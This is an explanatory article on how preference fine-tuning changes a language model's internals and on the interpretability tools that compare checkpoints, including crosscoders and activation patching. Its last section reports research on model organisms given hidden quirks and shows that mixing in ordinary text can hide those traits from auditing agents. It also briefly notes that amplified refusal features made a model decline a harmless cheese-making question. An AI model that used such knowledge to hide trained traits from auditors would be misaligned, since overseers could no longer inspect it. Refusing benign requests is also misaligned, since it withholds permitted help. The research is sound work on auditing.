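# How human preference feedback changes the internal representations of fine-tuned neural networks

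## What is preference fine-tuning, and what could it change inside a network?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training, used chiefly for language models, in which the network learns from judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it to turn a network that continues text into one that answers questions helpfully, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers can measure its effect on a network's answers fairly directly, but its effect inside the network is harder to establish because very different internal changes can produce the same answers.

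### From pretraining to preferences

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, so that it better predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, credit this stage with the network's general grasp of language, its world knowledge and its reasoning. The resulting base model is trained to predict the likely continuation of a document, which may not be a useful reply.

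The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the network still predicts tokens, but now in example answers that it should imitate. Preference fine-tuning then trains the network on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for preference fine-tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank between four and nine model answers per prompt. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used about 13,000 prompts and the ranking stage 33,000. The final reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a trained reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of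 the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the preference data were noisy.

Recent open recipes rely mostly on machine-made labels. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI trained with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, explained below), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For many of the preference pairs, nobody compared the two answers. The chosen one came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference set for the chat version contains 125,000 pairs of that kind, 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and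 loser from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 built from longer conversations. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage that also pairs answers from stronger and weaker models, on the reasoning that the gap in quality between the two answers drives learning more than the quality of either.

This stage can change behaviour substantially. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model of Ettinger and colleagues, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 42.2 to 69.7 and the score on the MATH benchmark from 74.4 to 86.6, while a safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. It used roughly an eighth as many prompts as SFT. Comparing the base model with the released network would combine the effects of all three later stages, so a study of preference training needs the checkpoint (the saved copy of the network) from just before that training began.

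### The model behind a label

A label records only which answer won. To get from there to a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the probability of the observed label is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

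where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. To get a feel for the scale, suppose that all of InstructGPT's comparisons were equally hard and that labellers judged independently. Agreement of 72.6% would then correspond to a win probability of about 0.84 and a reward gap of about 1.6.

In RLHF a separate network, the reward model, learns these scores. Developers usually take the SFT checkpoint, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

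The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the predicted labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it does not change the best network under the usual training objective either. Preference data therefore determine how answers to a prompt rank and how far apart their scores are, but not how good any answer is in absolute terms. This matters for anyone looking for "the reward" inside a trained network.

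### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the network $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the network's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference network $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the new network writes, and $\beta$ sets the price. The customary algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network writes an answer, the reward model scores it, the procedure subtracts the penalty, and PPO then nudges the weights so that answers with above-average totals become more probable.

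The penalty does more than slow things down. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the optimum is a network that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. With it, the optimum has a simple closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the old network as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

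If the SFT network answers a prompt politely with probability 0.2 and curtly with probability 0.8, the odds of a polite answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the polite answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the tilt multiplies those odds by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which gives odds of about 1.85 and a probability of about 0.65. With the same reward gap, the probability would be 0.93 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 0.40 at $\beta = 1$.

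The tilt only reweights answers the model can already give. An answer with probability zero keeps probability zero, and with these numbers a one-in-a-million answer remains rarer than one in a hundred thousand. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to teach a model odd traits through DPO. Some of the traits were absent from the model's normal behaviour, so the researchers first wrote the traits into 5% of the SFT data. In their view, preference training almost surely cannot instil a behaviour that is too improbable after SFT without damaging other abilities. A large enough reward or a small enough $\beta$ could in principle make almost any answer likely, but it would distort everything else that the reward affects.

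The same paper uses the formula to show how a single reward score can affect several properties of the output at once. If the reward is a sum of terms for helpfulness, politeness and length, for example, the exponential turns the sum into a product, and each property changes the output probabilities by its own factor. This separation assumes that the properties are statistically independent. A property that happens to correlate with the chosen answers also gets a factor, even if nobody meant to reward it.

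DPO reaches for the same optimum without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the tilt formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss on the network itself. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights under training and, leaving the prompt out of the notation, let $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ measure how much more probable an answer has become since the start. The loss is then

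$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the network still ranks in the wrong order. The quantity $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. In the politeness example, $0.5 \times [\log(0.65/0.2) - \log(0.35/0.8)]$ comes to 1, which is the reward gap the example started with.

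However, the loss on a single pair constrains the probabilities less than the tilt does. Suppose the network begins with probabilities of 0.2 for the polite answer, 0.4 for the curt one and 0.4 for everything else. If training lowers the polite answer to 0.15 and the curt one to about 0.04, the implicit reward gap is again 1, even though the polite answer has become less likely and other text more likely. Some of DPO's many variants aim to prevent this kind of drop in the chosen answer's probability.

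### The same output from different interiors

The discussion so far covers only the probabilities of answers. Two extreme cases show how little these probabilities determine what happens inside the network between the input and the output.

In one, the output changes completely but the network does not. A filter on the SFT network's answers keeps every polite one and keeps a curt one only with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, drawing again after each discard. Polite answers then make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.108), about 65%, of what gets through, exactly as the tilt requires. Korbak and colleagues treat such decoding-time methods and fine-tuning as two ways of approximating the same target distribution. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a working system on this idea for models that outsiders can reach only through an API. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel,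 uses a small separate network to estimate future reward, drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. In tests on simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting, it beat prompting alone and, given enough computation, models whose weights reinforcement learning had altered. The rewards came from the tasks and not from human labels, but the target formula is the same tilt.

In the opposite case, nearly all of a network's weights change but its behaviour doesn't. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, note that one can rotate a transformer's internal coordinate system, adjust every matrix that uses it to match, and get the same outputs. So a changed output or a changed weight is not enough on its own to show what kind of internal change took place.

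### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike its weights, depend on the input. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that properties of the text, such as politeness, correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that moving along a direction represents more or less of the property.

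Layers are of two types. Attention layers consist of several heads working in parallel, and a head's basic job is to move information: it takes something from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. For token $i$ its output is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, the attention pattern $A_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ draws from token $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what gets copied and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two matters are separable. Training could change where a head looks without changing what it carries, or the reverse.

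MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) work on each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write their output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

leaving out constant terms. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the residual stream matches the key. The function $f$, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero, converts the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds that much of $v_i$ to the stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still works from the same decomposition.

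The keys often respond to recognisable patterns. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and had graduate students inspect the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, and keys in upper layers to topics; one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. Some value vectors in the upper layers promoted a likely next word. A single neuron seldom determines a layer's prediction, though. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top next token was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

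A layer can also affect layers that don't immediately follow it, because whatever it adds to the residual stream stays there until something removes it. Multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. They derived this for toy models with only attention layers and ignored the rescaling step between layers, so it is an approximation in a full-sized network. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

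### Three levels of change

The first level is the weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact distance they moved, but the rotation example shows why that distance can mean little. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* mentions that its DPO stage used a much lower learning rate (a smaller step size) than pretraining or SFT. This suggests that the weights changed only slightly, but a small change in the right place can still have large effects.

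The second level is representations, the patterns of activation that encode properties of the text. Fine-tuning can change them in two easily confused ways. It can shift where a text falls along an existing direction in activation space, so that the network represents a neutral request as calling for more politeness than before. It can also change which direction encodes politeness, in which case a tool fitted to the old network would give wrong readings on the new one.

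The theory of causal abstraction gives a more careful definition of the third level, computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places it between the low-level facts about weights and the record of inputs and outputs, as the step-by-step procedure a network carries out. A network implements a procedure if its activations can be translated into the procedure's variables in a way that makes interventions match. This means that changing some activations and letting the network run on should give the same result, under the translation, as making the corresponding change to the procedure's variables.

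*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a simple procedure that takes four binary inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. The paper implements this procedure in a network with two hidden layers of four neurons. The first check corresponds to whether two particular neurons have the same value. If we run the network on one input but overwrite those two neurons with their values from another input, the output matches what the procedure would give if the result of its first check were replaced in the same way. Researchers call this kind of overwriting an interchange intervention or activation patching.

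They also discuss a second procedure, which performs the first check too but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and never uses the check. The two procedures give the same output for every input, but overwriting the result of the check flips the answer in the first and has no effect in the second. Computation can therefore differ even when behaviour is the same. In this sense, a network's computation has changed if a different step-by-step procedure now predicts the effects of interventions. If the old procedure still predicts them and only the values passing through it differ, the computation is the same, even though the representations on a given text have shifted.

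This definition has two problems. First, real networks match tidy procedures only approximately, so researchers measure the share of interventions whose effects a procedure predicts correctly, and "changed" becomes a matter of degree. The second problem is more basic. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations. A finding that fine-tuning preserved or replaced a computation therefore depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

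### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an MLP neuron in the SFT network has a value vector that makes courteous words more likely, and the network becomes more polite after preference training. At least four changes could explain this.

- **The network triggers existing machinery more often, or less.** Say that on a neutral request the match $x \cdot k$ used to be −0.2, which $f$ turns into zero, so the neuron added nothing. If earlier layers now shift the residual stream by 0.5 along the key, the coefficient becomes 0.3 and the courteous vector enters the stream. The neuron's own key and value have not moved.
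- **Something gates its output.** The neuron fires as it always did, but a later component cancels its contribution, or lets it through only under some condition. Here training might have loosened a gate that used to suppress politeness. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such parts in ordinary pretrained models: neurons and heads that appear to erase information by writing its negative back into the stream.
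- **Its parts are reconnected.** A head that carries the information that the user is upset, and the courteous neuron, both existed before, with virtual weights near zero between them. After training the connection is strong.
- **A new circuit forms.** Several components come to compute something that no part of the old network computed, for example an estimate of how a labeller would score the answer so far, and the network uses the result to pick its words.

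In the first case, the old procedure still predicts the effects of interventions, although different values flow through it. In the last two, a different procedure is needed to predict them. Gating falls in between. A gate needs a mechanism to compute its condition, and if training had to build that mechanism, the gate is itself a small new circuit. Enough reconnection among old parts also amounts to a new circuit.

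The tilt formula is weaker evidence for the milder outcomes than some people assume. It only reweights answers the network could already give, but it doesn't specify how the network produces them. Before training, a network might produce an occasional polite answer by continuing a pattern in the prompt, and after training it might produce many through a circuit that responds to the user's mood. The probability of a polite answer would rise from 0.2 to 0.65 whether or not the mechanism changed.

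## How do researchers compare a network before and after training?

Most studies compare activations because the distance between two sets of weights can be uninformative. Researchers run both networks on the same text and look for differences, which they call model diffing. The main tools are linear probes, sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and activation patching. These tools support different claims, and people often draw stronger conclusions from the results than the tool justifies.

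### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover some property of the text from a network's activations. Suppose the property is whether a request is harmful. Researchers collect requests with known labels, run the network on each, and save the residual stream $h$ at one layer and one token, often the last. They then fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

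matches the labels, and measure accuracy on requests they held back. The network's own weights stay fixed. High accuracy means that harmful and harmless requests differ along the direction $w$.

Finding a direction with a probe doesn't mean that the network uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) study this distinction in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using a memory task. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks and adds distracting text, and the model must then give the task that belongs to one name. On prompts that the open model gpt-oss-20B got wrong, a probe recovered the right task 73% of the time. This result alone doesn't show that the network had the answer and failed to output it.

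A small counterexample from the same paper shows that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose a network chooses between options 0 and 1. It always gives option 0 a score of 0, and it gives option 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1, so it always picks option 0. A probe on the hidden state can recover the right answer on every error, but so can a decoder that reads option 1's score, so no information was lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two kinds of decoder on the errors of a fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model and detected no advantage for the hidden state.

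Testing whether a network uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. In the same model, the researchers added a steering vector, a fixed shift in the activations, that pointed from the network's answer towards the probe's answer. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same size corrected 21. The network therefore responds to the direction, but this doesn't prove that it relies on the direction without the intervention.

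The result of a before-and-after comparison can depend heavily on whether researchers refit the probe. A frozen probe, fitted on the old checkpoint and applied unchanged to the new one, tests whether the property still lies along the old direction, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction carries it. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one works, the network still encodes the information, but along a different direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that frozen and refitted accuracy changed in different ways in released post-training checkpoints, so researchers who report only a frozen probe could mistake a change of encoding for a loss of information.

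### Sparse autoencoders

A probe only finds a property that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It has an encoder that turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_1, \dots, f_D$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt activation is accurate and uses few features at a time. Each $d_j$ is a direction, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages where $f_j$ is largest. A typical dictionary has tens of thousands of features, but perhaps 50 or 100 are active on a given token.

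The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to train an SAE on the old one and apply it to both. This describes both networks with the same set of features, but that set may lack a feature for something only the new network represents, and whatever it lacks ends up in the reconstruction error. Training a separate SAE on each network avoids this problem, but the two sets of features are hard to match. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that even two SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features.

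Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature's name is right. The same problem can also affect a newer tool, which replaces the list of features with a plain-text description of each activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A follow-up, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, started training one such tool from deliberately implausible descriptions. The trained tool reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

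### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to solve the matching problem. It is an SAE trained on two networks at once. Both networks process the same text, and each feature gets a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, one per network:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

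When only the chat model represents a concept, a base direction doesn't improve the crosscoder's reconstruction, so the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Researchers can therefore sort features into base-only, shared and chat-only by comparing the lengths of their base and chat directions.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this to the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features. Many made no sense to a human reader, and most were also in the base model.

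The cause was the L1 penalty, the usual way of keeping features sparse, which adds to the training loss each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. In a simplified case, suppose a concept contributes an amount $a$ to a network's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $c$. Training minimises $(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best $c$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of strength 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model gets reconstructed amounts of 4 and 0. The concept was in both networks, but the feature's base direction has shrunk to zero, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

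The other fault, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty adds up lengths instead of counting features. If a concept has strength 5 in both networks, the penalty is 5 + 5 whether the concept is represented as one shared feature or as two features, one base-only and one chat-only. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, even though it is the more accurate description. The researchers found pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions were identical.

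To detect these cases, they found the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature really is missing from the base model. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder had reconstructed, which reveals decoupling, and for the part it had missed, which reveals shrinkage. For many of the 3,176 features, the ratio for the reconstructed part fell in the same range as for shared features.

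The researchers replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, here about 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. The rule doesn't penalize length, so small contributions survive, and splitting a shared feature in two takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The new crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test. When the researchers compared equal numbers of top-ranked features from each version, the corrected version had more genuine ones.

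The surviving features are fairly specific. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with a strength of 76 on a question about building a bomb and zero on a statement of dislike for French people. Another responds to the statement but not the question, and seems to track stereotypes. A third reaches 57 when a user asks the model when it was scared, but only 16 when the user asks when people in general are scared. Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information or a requested answer length. A companion post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), reports that amplifying the refusal features made the chat model decline to explain how to make cheese.

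Many of the chat-only features fire on the chat template, the special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. About 40% fire mainly on these tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations on them. This is probably because the tokens, which mean little in themselves, come after the whole request and just before the answer, so they are a convenient place to gather a summary of what the user wants. Minder and colleagues cite other studies that found chat models doing this, including for the decision to refuse.

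Even the corrected crosscoder method can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now fires in different places, as its developers acknowledge. A chat-only feature could therefore reflect either a new circuit or an existing one with new triggers, a distinction that matters for the four possible outcomes in the previous section.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because training favours shared features, which reduce the error for both networks while taking up only one place in the dictionary. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a version that reserves a separate section for each network's exclusive features. The technical paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), tests this version on pairs of unrelated models, using 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. In one comparison, it recovered a feature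 for Chinese Communist Party rhetoric in all five attempts. However, Anthropic notes that the tool doesn't show whether a feature came from a deliberate training decision or from the data. Two stages of one model usually differ much less than unrelated models do, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect such subtle shifts.

### Patching activations between checkpoints

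The previous section described patching with activations from a different input. To compare checkpoints, researchers keep the input the same and take the activations from the other network. They run the base model up to some layer, copy its activations into the chat model, and run the chat model's remaining layers. They then measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones. Finally, they restore parts of the chat model's original activations and see how much the divergence shrinks.

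Minder and colleagues used this to check whether their features affect behaviour. Restoring everything the crosscoder captured closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first few tokens, where the two models differ most. On those early tokens, restoring the more chat-specific half of the corrected crosscoder's top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, while restoring the less specific half closed 6%. Restoring only the chat model's activations at the template tokens closed about as much of the gap as the more specific half, which supports the idea that much of the chat behaviour depends on these positions.

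However, the crosscoder left a lot out. In the companion post's figures, its reconstruction and the part it failed to reconstruct each closed about 60% of the gap. The two overlap, so they don't have to add up to 100%. Dumas and colleagues then tried the simpler method of subtracting the base activations from the chat activations and training an ordinary SAE on the difference. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. This may well be the better default for finding what changed between two closely related checkpoints, though so far the comparison rests mainly on one pair of small models.

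Researchers can also swap whole layers. Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of the Gemma base model with those of the chat model. With half of them replaced, the hybrid followed instructions, but when asked who had trained it, it named OpenAI and ChatGPT. It gave the correct answer, Google, only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the early chat layers represent the speaker as a chatbot, and that the later base layers identify it as the chatbot most familiar from the pretraining text.

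Patching gives limited causal evidence. An activation copied at layer 13 contains the results of all the layers below, so the experiment shows that a relevant difference exists by that point but not how it arose. The hybrid network was also never trained as a whole. If the two checkpoints now represent information in different coordinates, a copied activation can disrupt the hybrid for that reason alone.

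### Differences between identical runs

All these methods will find some difference between any two checkpoints. Chen and colleagues asked how much of that difference would reappear after retraining with the same recipe and a different random seed. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, applied the same SAE to every checkpoint, and recorded which features at layer 14 tended to be active together with which features at layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs from each checkpoint and defined the distance between two checkpoints as the share of their combined pairs that appeared in only one of them.

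After 29 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trained networks were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model. Reruns of the same SFT recipe were 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, more than half as far. SFT clearly had an effect, but chance would have accounted for much of the difference in any single comparison.

The DPO networks differed from one another almost as much as they differed from the base model. After the same number of steps, they lay 0.032 to 0.036 from the base and 0.030 to 0.033 from one another. Only one of the four runs was further from the base than any two runs were from each other. At 12 and at 60 steps, three of the four were, with no consistent trend. This suggests that much of the shift in each DPO run was specific to that run, though all four may also have shared a small change. The experiment trained only small add-on matrices on a narrow function-calling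 task, so the shift from a full-scale preference stage might be easier to distinguish from the variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues also show that four reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/5 under their test, however large the effect looks. Most published comparisons have no reruns. This matters when studies rank training methods by how much they change a network, as in a 2026 comparison of six alignment algorithms by Sinha and colleagues.

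Researchers can also measure the base model to check whether a pattern was there before training. In one Qwen network trained with reinforcement learning, the top 1% of features received a very large share of the connections, but that share was already 42.7% in the base model.

### Which stage caused the change?

The Gemma study compared a base model with a finished chat model, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the other stages, which may even counteract them. For example, the 7-billion-parameter chat model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 16.5 on PopQA, a test of factual recall, after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. Someone comparing only the SFT checkpoint with the final model would see a small loss and might blame preference training with DPO, which raised the score.

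The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 and its earlier Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1. Researchers can compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints to isolate the effect of preference training.

Comparing Olmo 3 checkpoints requires knowing which checkpoint each was trained from. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which doesn't. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints and describes how each was derived from the others. The SFT stage of Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so comparing the base with Instruct-SFT covers two rounds of SFT. Other variants, called RL-Zero, apply reinforcement learning directly to the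 base model, so researchers can use them to study that stage without the other two.

The training stages also overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base training, so a chat-related feature in the Olmo 3 base model may come from that material rather than from ordinary web text. The reinforcement learning stage also covers more than questions with checkable answers. About a fifth of its prompts for the Think model are general chat, where another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores the replies. Some of the effects of "preference" may therefore arise after DPO.

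Researchers can also separate the effects of different training stages by comparing models trained separately from the same base model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT version and another on the base model and its reinforcement-learning version. In both comparisons, most features have directions of similar length in the two networks. The two kinds of training differ in the rare features that are strongly specific to one network. To follow a single stage, researchers can compare checkpoints saved during it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tracks a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on arithmetic, with rewards for correct answers and no preference labels. The internal representation of reasoning errors stayed about the same, and the only change the study could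 detect was concentrated at the final answer token.

Isolating the preference stage still doesn't isolate the effect of *human* preferences. UltraFeedback, a preference set that many open recipes have used or copied, contains a language model's judgements of answers by other language models. Tülu 3 followed the same procedure with GPT-4o as the judge. Olmo 3's preference data, called Dolci, relies less on judging. The Instruct set still includes GPT-judged pairs, but all 200,000 pairs in the Think model's set simply prefer a large model's answer to a small one's. Dolci reuses tens of thousands of UltraFeedback prompts, but with new answers and labels. People wrote many of the prompts in these sets, for example in real conversations with chatbots, but they didn't choose the preferred answers.

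The details of this process can shape what a network learns. When Ettinger and colleagues upgraded the judge to GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the answers, the resulting network was no better, and did worse on some tests. They suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ much, and fixed the problem by always including weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. Both the judge and the large-versus-small rule also favoured long answers, so they dropped pairs from the chat data that differed by more than 100 tokens. An internal change after DPO on Dolci is thus a response to the contrast between strong and weak models, with some of the length difference removed. It doesn't show whether human labels would have caused the same change.

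### Models that are unusually easy to read

To test a diffing method, researchers need a model whose changes they already know. They usually make one, called a model organism, by training a model to have a peculiar trait, such as a belief in false facts about baking. They then check whether the method reveals the trait. But this training may leave much clearer traces than ordinary preference tuning does.

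Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested this on 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the trained trait and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They converted this average into related words and, separately, added it to the model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on baking facts, the first method produced words like "culinary", and the second made the model write recipe-like text in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent given these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

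The researchers attribute this to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a network can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the trained model's activations along the average-difference direction with the original model's. All three models they examined then did worse on the training documents, and two did better on ordinary text. In the third, a small Gemma 3 model, replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive, apparently because its activations had drifted far from the original's. This is the problem with patching described above.

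To weaken the traces, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training data. One part in ten weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts the agent on average could no longer identify even the general subject. In one of the three models, the mixing also weakened the belief in the false facts. Standard chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no trace of this kind. A method that works well on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore find nothing in a preference-tuned one.

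In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the role of the training recipe. They built 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: the false baking facts, a bias towards Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven recipes and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This meant that differences in how easy a quirk was to detect could not simply reflect how strong it was.

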